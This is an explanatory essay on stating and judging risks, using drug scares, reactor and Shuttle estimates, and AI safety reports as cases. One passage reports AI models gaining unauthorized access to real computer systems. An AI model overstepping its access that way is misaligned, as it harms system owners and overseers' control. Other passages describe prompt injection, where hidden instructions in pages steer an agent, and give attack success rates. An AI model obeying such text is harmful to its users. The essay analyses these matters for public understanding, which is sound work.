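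Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, used birth records and monthly statistics to look for a sudden change after the warning, which slower trends could not explain. Conceptions rose by about 7 percent, abortions by 9 percent and births by 6 to 7 percent. The BBC put the rise in abortions over the following year at 8 percent. That is about 12,000 more abortions, since England and Wales had roughly 150,000 a year at the time. An early report of a 100 percent rise in Bristol deserves much less weight because it covers only one city in the first months.

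The rise is fairly well established, but its cause is less clear. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that the number of women with a prescription for the pill hardly changed, and that most of the change was women switching to older types. But prescriptions don't show whether women stopped halfway through a packet or switched incorrectly, either of which could have led to pregnancies.

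The higher clot risk was probably real. A later analysis of a large British database supported it (Hollander, *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link Between Third-Generation Pills and Venous Thromboembolism*). In 1999 the British regulator lowered its estimate from a doubling to a 1.7-fold increase, which would be about one extra case in 10,000.

Pregnancy carries about twice the clot risk of a third-generation pill, according to The Independent's *A bitter pill to swallow*. A better warning could have read: "Each year, about one in 7,000 women on the older pills gets a clot, and about two in 7,000 on the newer ones, compared with about four in 7,000 pregnant women. Keep taking your pill until you have a replacement."

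When the worry returned in 1999, the British government pointed out that pregnancy is much riskier than any brand of pill (*Third-generation OCs safe, health officials say*, 1999). That comparison helps a woman decide whether to use the pill at all, but it is less useful for choosing between two pills, since the older one also prevents pregnancy and has the lower clot risk.

### Micromorts, risk ladders and nines

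A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, a unit proposed by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. Multiplying a chance of death by a million converts it to micromorts. *Understanding uncertainty* (Spiegelhalter and Pearson, 2010), an article for the mathematics magazine Plus, gives the risk of a general anaesthetic as one death in 100,000 operations, or 10 micromorts per operation.

If the medicine service gives one fatal dose in every million answers, each answer carries a risk of 1 micromort. That unit counts only deaths, so it leaves out the 99 short illnesses per million answers in the earlier breakdown. It also does not reflect how often someone takes the risk.

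A risk ladder lists dangers in order of size so that readers can see where a new one fits. This one uses micromorts, with the figure for a marathon from Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* and the American road death rate in Kalra and Paddock's study:

| Activity | Micromorts |
|---|---|
| Asking the medicine service one question a day for a year | 365 |
| Having one general anaesthetic | 10 |
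| Running one marathon | 7 |
| Driving 100 miles in the United States | 1 |
| Asking the medicine service one question | 1 |

The service appears at both the top and the bottom of the ladder, because a year of use is 365 times the exposure of one question. An operator who showed only the bottom row could truthfully say that asking a question is safer than running a marathon. Filling the other rows with extreme sports would also make almost anything look safe.

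The mathematician Terence Tao proposed a different scale, which counts the nines in a success rate. In Tao's *Nines of safety* (2021), 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. For other rates,

nines of safety = −log₁₀(failure rate)

Tao argues for the scale because percentages hide large differences near 100. Going from 98 to 99 percent success halves the failures and adds 0.3 nines, while going from 50 to 51 percent barely reduces them and adds 0.01. Nines also make repeated exposure easy to calculate. If failures are independent and not too likely, repeating an activity k times removes about log₁₀(k) nines. For example, one wrong dose in 10,000 answers is four nines per answer. Asking one question a day for a year removes about 2.6 nines and leaves 1.4, which is about a 4 percent chance of at least one wrong dose.

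Tao defines nines for a stated group of people and period of time, but they are easy to quote without either. The Technium, a technology blog, gives American drivers eight nines per mile against fatal crashes and six against injury crashes. Over 10,000 miles, the same drivers have about four nines against fatal crashes and two against injury crashes. So a driver can be called "99.999999 percent safe" or "99 percent safe", depending on the harm and the distance, and the number of nines doesn't indicate how severe the harm is.

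Nines probably suit engineers better than the public. A reader who doesn't know that the scale is logarithmic could think that going from three nines to four is a modest improvement, when it removes nine failures in ten.

### Reactors and meteor strikes

In the early 1970s, the US government wanted to know the probability of a major reactor accident, which had never happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* describes how a team under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor, calculated the probabilities of the chains of component failures that could cause one. The result was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose executive summary compared reactor accidents with other dangers, including meteor strikes, and concluded that the risk was very small. According to the press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

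In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's general method but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group believed that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in those probabilities, partly because data were scarce and partly because the study team could not quantify common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. It also said that the executive summary described the study poorly and understated both the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident.

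In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, but told its staff to show the wide range of uncertainty whenever they compared the study's results with other risks.

The reactor figures came from a model, while figures for dangers such as car crashes come from counting deaths. A chart that shows both as similar lines hides this difference. The conclusion might still have held with an honest uncertainty range. Even at 1,000 times the published figure, the risk to a plant's neighbors would have been one in five million per year. But readers of the summary had no way to judge whether an error of that size was plausible.

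A government deciding whether to build a reactor needs to compare it with coal or gas plants that produce the same amount of power, and to count deaths from cancer years later as well as immediate deaths. The meteor comparison would not have helped with this decision, even with perfect numbers, because meteor strikes are not an alternative to reactors.

### Compare with a real alternative

A fair comparison uses the same harm, period and population for both sides, and compares the system with something people could use instead. For AI, the alternative is often a person doing the same task. Waymo's comparison with human drivers follows these rules fairly closely because it uses the same areas and classes of crash.

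Suppose the operator of the medicine service finds errors in 2 percent of its answers about doses, and a published study finds errors in 3 percent of the prescriptions that pharmacists fill. The service isn't necessarily better, because the pharmacists' errors may include wrong labels, and their patients may be sicker or take more drugs.

A fairer test would give the service and a group of pharmacists the same 5,000 questions, drawn at random from real use. Both would work with the information and time they normally have, and graders would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The operator would also have to say what kind of pharmacists took part, since newly qualified ones may make more mistakes than specialists.

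Suppose the service and the pharmacists answer the same number of questions. The service gets 100 wrong, 20 of them dangerously, and the pharmacists get 50 wrong, two of them dangerously. Comparing only overall error rates would show the service making twice as many errors, but not that it makes ten times as many dangerous ones. The operator should also report how often each declined to answer, because a pharmacist who asks to see the packet first has neither made an error nor answered the question.

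The best alternative can differ between users. At three in the morning, many people can't reach a pharmacist and will search the web or guess. If they would get the dose wrong 5 percent of the time, the service helps them even though it is worse than a pharmacist. If a hospital has a pharmacist check every answer, the useful comparison is between a pharmacist with the service and one without it.

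### The Space Shuttle estimates

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a Shuttle was to be lost on a flight. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official accident report, gives their estimates, which ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

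The evidence behind the two figures was very different, although they look equally precise. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman pointed out that this could mean either that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

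The Shuttle's flight record could not show which estimate was right. It had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before the Challenger accident, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its failure rate was about 12 percent, far above both estimates. But the seals between sections of the booster rockets had eroded on some of those flights, which they were not designed to do. Officials treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable, while Feynman saw the erosion as a warning.

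NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. Anyone who had asked both groups for the basis of their estimates could have seen in advance which estimate deserved more trust.

### Whether ranges reduce trust

Organizations sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

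*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using as the statistic the share of people in their seventies with COVID-19 who needed hospital care. The table shows the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone. The 2020 figures pool the four online experiments.

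| What readers saw besides the number | Trust in the number, 2020 | Trust in the number, 2023 | Trust in the source, 2020 | Trust in the source, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.03 | No clear change |
| A sentence saying it was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

A range slightly reduced trust in the number and hardly affected trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence reduced trust more in both studies. In the fifth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw the unemployment rate with or without a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent, and the range had no detectable effect on either kind of trust. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges around current and predicted COVID-19 deaths did not significantly reduce trust.

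This may be partly because readers don't make much use of ranges. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain. In the second study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range rated the number no more uncertain than those who saw none. A report may therefore need to explain what the range means for a decision, for example that even its upper end is below the pharmacists' error rate.

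Other research broadly agrees that the average effect is small. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, though most of the studies used invented situations with no real communicator. Findings differ more on whether readers' prior beliefs matter. Van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to immigration did not change how people reacted to uncertainty in migration figures, but *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) concludes that prior beliefs do affect the reaction.

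These experiments mostly concerned official statistics and scientific findings. A company reporting its own AI system's failures has more to gain from a favorable number, so readers might react differently.

### Put both kinds of doubt in one sentence

The ranges described so far show the uncertainty in a number, taking the evidence behind it as given. For a failure rate, this is usually sampling error, meaning another random test of the same size would give a somewhat different result. The other kind of uncertainty is about the evidence itself, such as whether the test questions resemble real ones or whether the grader misses failures. Kerr and colleagues call the first kind direct uncertainty and the second indirect.

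A larger test reduces sampling error but does not fix a bad method. For example, more searches would not have made Oumi's challenge set a fair sample of what people ask Google. A report that gives only the statistical margin of error leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the method.

Readers don't seem to doubt evidence unless they are told it is weak. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection prevents infection. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information 0.25 standard deviations less than people told nothing about its quality. People told that it was high quality reacted much like those told nothing. So a report that doesn't mention that its evidence is weak will probably get the trust that strong evidence deserves,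 and telling readers the truth is worth losing some of that trust.

Suppose the operator tested 10,000 answers to questions in English and found ten wrong doses, which gives an interval of about 5 to 18 per 10,000. The operator can state both kinds of doubt in one sentence: "We found 10 wrong doses in 10,000 test answers, which suggests a rate of 5 to 18 per 10,000 for questions like these, but we tested only in English, and the rate in other languages may be higher." The words "for questions like these" limit the range to what the test can support. The last part identifies the weakness and the direction in which it probably biases the result, which is much more useful than "results may vary".

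The operator can sometimes also quantify its doubt about the method. If its earlier forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, it can publish that factor beside the new forecast. It should not quietly widen the statistical range to allow for a bad method, because readers would think a larger test could narrow it.

Stating both statistical and overall uncertainty may reduce trust somewhat. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* found that, in Norway, showing a margin of error together with a plain-language statement about overall certainty reduced trust in the information. In the paper's American trial, the reduction was much smaller and not statistically significant.

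## Judge whether the remaining failures are acceptable

Even with a good estimate, a range and a fair comparison, the operator of the medicine service has to decide whether the failure rate is acceptable. If the operator waits for the result before choosing a standard, it will be tempted to choose one that the result meets. Regulators in other fields try to avoid this by setting a risk threshold, the level of risk above which they will not accept a system, before anyone tests it.

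### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The limit of one in a billion in aviation comes from a short calculation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives its history. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, and wanted Concorde to stay below that. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so they later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

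1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The tenth and the hundred were both rough assumptions. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each exactly at its limit, its systems alone would cause one catastrophe per million hours, which is the rate the regulators started with for all causes combined.

Less severe failures have looser limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
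|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A limit on accidents per hour does not limit the total number of accidents, which also depends on how many hours are flown. At one accident per 10 million hours, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year will average one accident a year, and a fleet that flies 50 million will average five. To limit the total, an operator has to choose an acceptable total first and calculate the rate from it. Suppose the operator of the medicine service will tolerate at most one fatal dose in ten years. The service gives 3.65 billion answers in that time, so the limit is one in 3.65 billion answers. If there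 are ten different ways to produce a fatal dose, each gets a limit of one in 36.5 billion. A rival with a hundredth of the traffic could tolerate the same number of fatal doses with a limit 100 times looser. For doses that cause a short illness, the operator might tolerate 100 a year, which allows one in 3.65 million answers.

To certify an aircraft, the FAA requires more than a low enough calculated probability of failure. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be capable of causing a catastrophe, and the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also says that its probability figures are not goals for accident rates.

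Since nobody can test for a billion hours, engineers calculate the rate from the parts. If a catastrophe requires two independent components to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail together once in 10 billion hours. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined development process, in which they define all the requirements and verify that the design meets them. Developers of language models can't easily use either method, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and nobody has a complete list of requirements for how it should respond to every possible question.

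### Limits for one person and for large accidents

Britain's approach grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the inquiry's head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to the document HSE then wrote, Layfield argued that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk but that the public had too little information. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond nuclear power.

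HSE divides risks into three regions. It normally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The limit for workers roughly matched the risk that miners, quarry workers and deep-sea fishermen already faced, so it is lenient for most other jobs.

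Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk between these limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. An employer who reduces a worker's risk to 1 in 2,000 therefore still has to look for further improvements. Suppose a safety valve costs 100,000 euros a year and would prevent one death every 50 years on average. If society values preventing a death at 2 million euros, the benefit is 40,000 euros a year, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve. British law requires the valve unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and a cost of two and a half times the benefit may not meet that standard.

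For accidents that kill many people, regulators draw limit lines on F-N curves. Under HSE's guidance, an accident at a single site that kills 50 or more people should not be more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Engineers often extend this point into a line on which a tenfold increase in deaths requires a tenfold lower frequency. The Dutch guide line is steeper, requiring a hundredfold lower frequency for the same increase, and applies to accidents with ten or more deaths.

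The slope strongly affects how the earlier examples compare: system A, which kills one person every year, and system B, which kills 100 people once a century. If the British line extends down to single deaths, both systems exceed it by a factor of 100. On the Dutch line, system B exceeds the limit by a factor of 100,000, while system A never reaches the line. Engineers could agree on every probability and still disagree about which system is worse, because the slope depends on how much worse a large accident is than many small ones.

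### Total harm and the risk to each person

With one fatal dose per million answers and a million answers a day, the medicine service kills about 365 people a year. The risk to each user for that same number of deaths depends on how many people use the service. If a million people each ask one question a day, each has a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,700, well above HSE's limit for the public. If 365 million people each ask one question a year, each has a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which is at the edge of HSE's "broadly acceptable" range.

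Someone who judges by total harm will treat these cases alike, but someone who thinks a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it will object much more to the risk for the million daily users, since each person in the larger group has at most a tiny chance of dying. Still, 365 people in the larger group will die, and it will be little comfort to their families that the chance was tiny. This objection to judging each person's risk separately is convincing for systems with hundreds of millions of users. Limits such as HSE's come from industrial sites with perhaps a few thousand workers and neighbors, where a risk of 1 in a million for each person makes a death very unlikely.

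Limits on individual risk are still useful, because the expected number of deaths can be small even when some people face an extreme risk. If 100 people each have a 1 in 100 chance of dying, only one death is expected, but few people would think it fair to ask them to bear that risk for everyone else's convenience.

### Benefit and consent

HSE's stricter limit for the public fits a common view that people may accept more risk for themselves than others may impose on them. A worker at a chemical plant earns a wage and can leave, while a neighbor may get nothing from the plant. Primatech (2012), a consultancy, argues that some caution in public limits is appropriate because the risk is involuntary. Dutch limits on public risk are cautious in this way because they use the risk at a location, which is the highest risk anyone could face by staying there all the time.

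Consent is often weaker than it looks. A worker may accept a risk because no other job is available, and people who use a chatbot have rarely seen its failure rate. Requiring consent from everyone at risk would also go too far, because it would prohibit road traffic, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. For imposed risks, it may be more reasonable to ask whether the people who bear them also benefit from the practice as a whole. Most pedestrians benefit from road traffic, which includes ambulances and deliveries. Someone whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may have gained much less from the model than its users did.

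### A hundred deaths at once

One accident that kills 100 people can do more harm than 100 separate deaths, because it can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and make people abandon a useful technology. But each death is as great a loss to the person and their family whether or not others die on the same day, and giving large accidents extra weight can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can afford to prevent either an accident that kills 100 people once a century or two single deaths a year. If it chooses to prevent the accident because it gives large accidents extra weight, about 100 more people will die over the century.

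A regulator can avoid some of this conflict by estimating the wider damage separately instead of multiplying the number of deaths by an arbitrary factor. The case for extra weight is strongest for disasters so large that a society could not recover, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

### The cost of demanding almost no risk

Refusing to accept any failures can do more harm than the failures would. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes wanting "zero tolerance" for help with biological weapons. Filters that miss very few dangerous requests also block many legitimate ones, and Amodei reports that biologists joke about how restrictive Anthropic's filters are. Competitors advertise that theirs are more permissive.

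Suppose a million biology questions a day include ten dangerous ones. A stricter filter that catches 99.9 percent of the dangerous questions instead of 99 percent will stop about 33 more a year. If it also wrongly blocks 5 percent of the legitimate questions instead of 1 percent, it will block about 40,000 more of them a day. That tradeoff would be absurd if the dangerous questions could lead to a mild illness at worst, but it might be a good one if one of those 33 could help somebody start a pandemic.

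Refusals can also be failures. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, as Anthropic has pointed out, a model could score well on a refusal-based test by declining every question about suicide, though declining to engage with someone in crisis does harm.

The best reply to this argument about lost benefits is that a developer who makes it usually receives a large share of those benefits, while other people bear much of the risk. Delay also tends to postpone benefits rather than destroy them, whereas some harms are permanent. Both points are reasons to have someone other than the developer check the estimate of the benefits, though neither supports demanding zero risk.

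### What AI rules and company frameworks require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models have to state in advance how they will decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. They define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code lets each company choose the acceptable level of risk and sets no maximum probability of harm. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations used in training only helps to determine which models face stricter rules.

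Company frameworks also rely mostly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, instead of risk thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no numerical limit on the probability of that harm and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI used the same phrase for GPT-5.6, whose three models it treats as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists critical capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without additional protection. The company must then argue that its protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but the framework does not put a number on "acceptable".

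Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) relies on regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy's main design principle as flexibility and a "strong argument", and notes that the company can change the contents at any time. Critics object that Anthropic gave up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was low enough. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the headings of the main claims use phrases such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

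Ratings such as "low" make changes in risk hard to interpret. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's rating for misalignment went from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

For more ordinary failures, OpenAI gives failure rates but not the threshold it judges them against. In discussing GPT-5.6's forecast rate of sexual content, OpenAI says the model meets a "safety bar" but doesn't say where the bar is. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model met the bar easily or barely, or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the forecast.

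### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims

In its August report, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

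These findings are compatible, just as a test can give a low estimate and a high upper limit. Suppose that Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 90 percent of the time if the risk were low, and 60 percent of the time if it were high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should, after reading the verdict, put the chance that the risk is low at only 60 percent. The reason for the reviewers' agreement also matters, because if the risk is low because the models lack certain abilities, a more capable model needs a new argument.

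The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

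In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic shared much more non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even when a capability threshold is fixed in advance, people can still dispute whether a model has reached it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report. There may be good reasons for such a change, but judging the same model against both thresholds would show readers how much the change affects the result.

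### Are numerical limits for AI credible yet?

A numerical limit would let outsiders check a company's decision and compare it with what society accepts elsewhere. A yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would by itself put every member of the public over HSE's limit for individual risk. A company that thinks its models are safer than that could publish its estimate and reasoning.

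*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. It recommends basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough.

Their caution seems right for catastrophes. Extended to an accident that killed a million people, the British limit line would allow one such accident every 100 million years, and the Dutch line one every million billion years. Nobody can show by testing that an AI model meets either limit, and a company that had to produce such a number could choose assumptions that produced an acceptable one. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit can't be tested directly either, but fail-safe designs and decades of flying have shown that the method works acceptably there.

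Some of aviation's other rules may be easier to apply to AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. That is about one in 120 million transcripts, or one in 2.3 million of the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged for closer review. Both rates are low, but this kind of failure has happened, so under the FAA's rule a low calculated probability would not be enough to dismiss it. In all four cases, the same partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have been a reason to add a second barrier, without anyone having to estimate a probability.

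For common failures, developers can set numerical limits now. The operator of the medicine service could announce before testing that it will launch only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of wrong doses is at most 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent answers with no wrong doses would meet this standard. But a service with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the maximum, would pass only 22 percent of the time. With 300,000 answers, the standard would allow up to 20 wrong doses, and the same service would pass 92 percent of the time. The operator should therefore set the size of the test in advance, along with the limit, rather than add questions until the service passes.

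## Check a published AI safety report and rewrite its claims

Digital Trends reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. The test can't show that ChatGPT responds safely to 99 percent of suicidal teenagers, though a parent could easily conclude that from the figure. The narrower result about simulated conversations is also less certain than it looks.

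### What the 99 percent is based on

The news report doesn't name the test or the models, but OpenAI's system cards describe a test that fits. In it, the model talks about self-harm with a simulated user, whose messages depend on the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that ChatGPT switched to in August, gives six self-harm scores from this test. They range from 81.6 to 96.7 percent, and none is 99 or 86 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also has a section on this test. OpenAI published that card three days before the Wall Street Journal article that Digital Trends summarizes, so the 99 percent may come from that card.

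If the claim does come from this test, OpenAI's published descriptions answer about half of the questions a reader needs to ask:

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | A response that violates OpenAI's safety policies |
| Out of what? | All the model's responses in the simulated conversations |
| On how many cases? | Not stated in the August card's account of the test |
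| Graded by whom? | Not stated there either |
| How close to ordinary use? | Not close, because OpenAI made the test deliberately difficult |
| At what exposure? | More than a billion weekly users, and a year-old estimate that 0.15 percent of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| With what severity? | Not stated, and every violation counts the same |

The August results help estimate the missing number of cases. In simulated conversations about emotional reliance, the failure rate rose from 1.1 percent for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 3.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant. At the usual 5 percent level, such a rise would normally be significant with more than about 250 independent responses per model. The effective sample size was therefore probably smaller, even if the conversations contained thousands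 of messages. If the test behind the 99 percent was about as large, the remaining 1 percent represents only two or three failures, and the true failure rate in such conversations could be from about 0.1 to 3.5 percent.

A rate per response is also a poor guide to how many conversations go wrong. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with people in crisis, averaging about 20 messages each. If ten of those messages come from the model, a failure rate of 1 percent per response means 1 to 10 percent of conversations contain at least one bad response. The share is 1 percent if every response in the affected conversations is bad, and 10 percent if no conversation has more than one bad response.

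### Better than which earlier model?

The comparison with "an earlier model" depends heavily on which one OpenAI chose. In August, the failure rates on the self-harm test were:

| Model | Responses that violated policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 8.9% |

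OpenAI could accurately have announced either that GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly halved the failure rate of GPT-5.3 Instant or that Sol failed three times as often as the model it was replacing. In the card, OpenAI discloses that self-harm results got significantly worse, but adds that it saw no increase in undesirable responses in experiments with live users. Those experiments are better evidence than a simulation if they were large enough to detect a tripling of a rare failure, but the card gives no figures for them.

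An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports that "safe-response performance" in long conversations improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases, but it doesn't give the starting rate. If the share of safe responses rose from 40 to 60 percent, failures fell by a third. If it rose from 66 to 99 percent, nearly all of them disappeared.

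Independent testing supports the general claim of progress. Transluce tested 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies, and found that newer ones respond much better to users in obvious crisis. But according to Axios' *Study* (2026), most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar writing when the user's distress should have been apparent. A model could easily score 99 percent on open conversations about self-harm and still fail in this way.

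A version of OpenAI's claim for non-specialists could read:

> About 1 in 100 responses from OpenAI's newer models broke the company's safety rules in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 14 in 100 for an earlier model. The reported figures do not include how many conversations OpenAI tested, how many contained at least one bad response, or how dangerous the worst responses were. They also do not show how often real people in distress get a bad response from ChatGPT.

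This version is longer and less reassuring than "99 percent safe", but it still reports OpenAI's large improvement. It leaves out the estimate of 1 to 10 percent of conversations because that estimate assumes ten responses per conversation, a figure from someone else's test.

### An eighteenfold improvement that looks like four points

The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a result that is more impressive than it sounds. In an internal test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads, resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, a gain of less than four percentage points. But the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. Out of a million such attacks, about 2,100 would succeed instead of 37,700.

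The improvement was smaller in a test that OpenAI ran with Gray Swan, using 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's public contests. An estimated 8.5 percent of attacks on Astra succeeded at least once within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold reduction. Repetition explains only part of the gap between 8.5 percent and the 0.21 percent in the internal test, because 15 independent attempts with a 0.21 percent chance each would succeed at least once about 3 percent of the time. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red for the internal test, so Astra may have been better prepared for that test than for attacks that people invented.

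Someone deciding whether to let an agent read their email would need both results:

> In OpenAI's automated test, hidden instructions succeeded about 2 times in 1,000, down from 38. In a separate test with difficult attacks, about 1 in 12 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from about 1 in 4. Neither test measures how often an agent will meet such an attack in ordinary use.

### Scores for teenagers

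OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its results for users under 18, like those from its other challenge sets, do not show how often failures happen in typical use. The August card carries the same warning and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 19.2 percent of the cases about eating disorders and 1.3 percent of those about self-harm. Without the warning, readers could wrongly conclude that one in five teenagers who ask about dieting will get a harmful answer, or that the problem of harmful answers about self-harm is almost solved.

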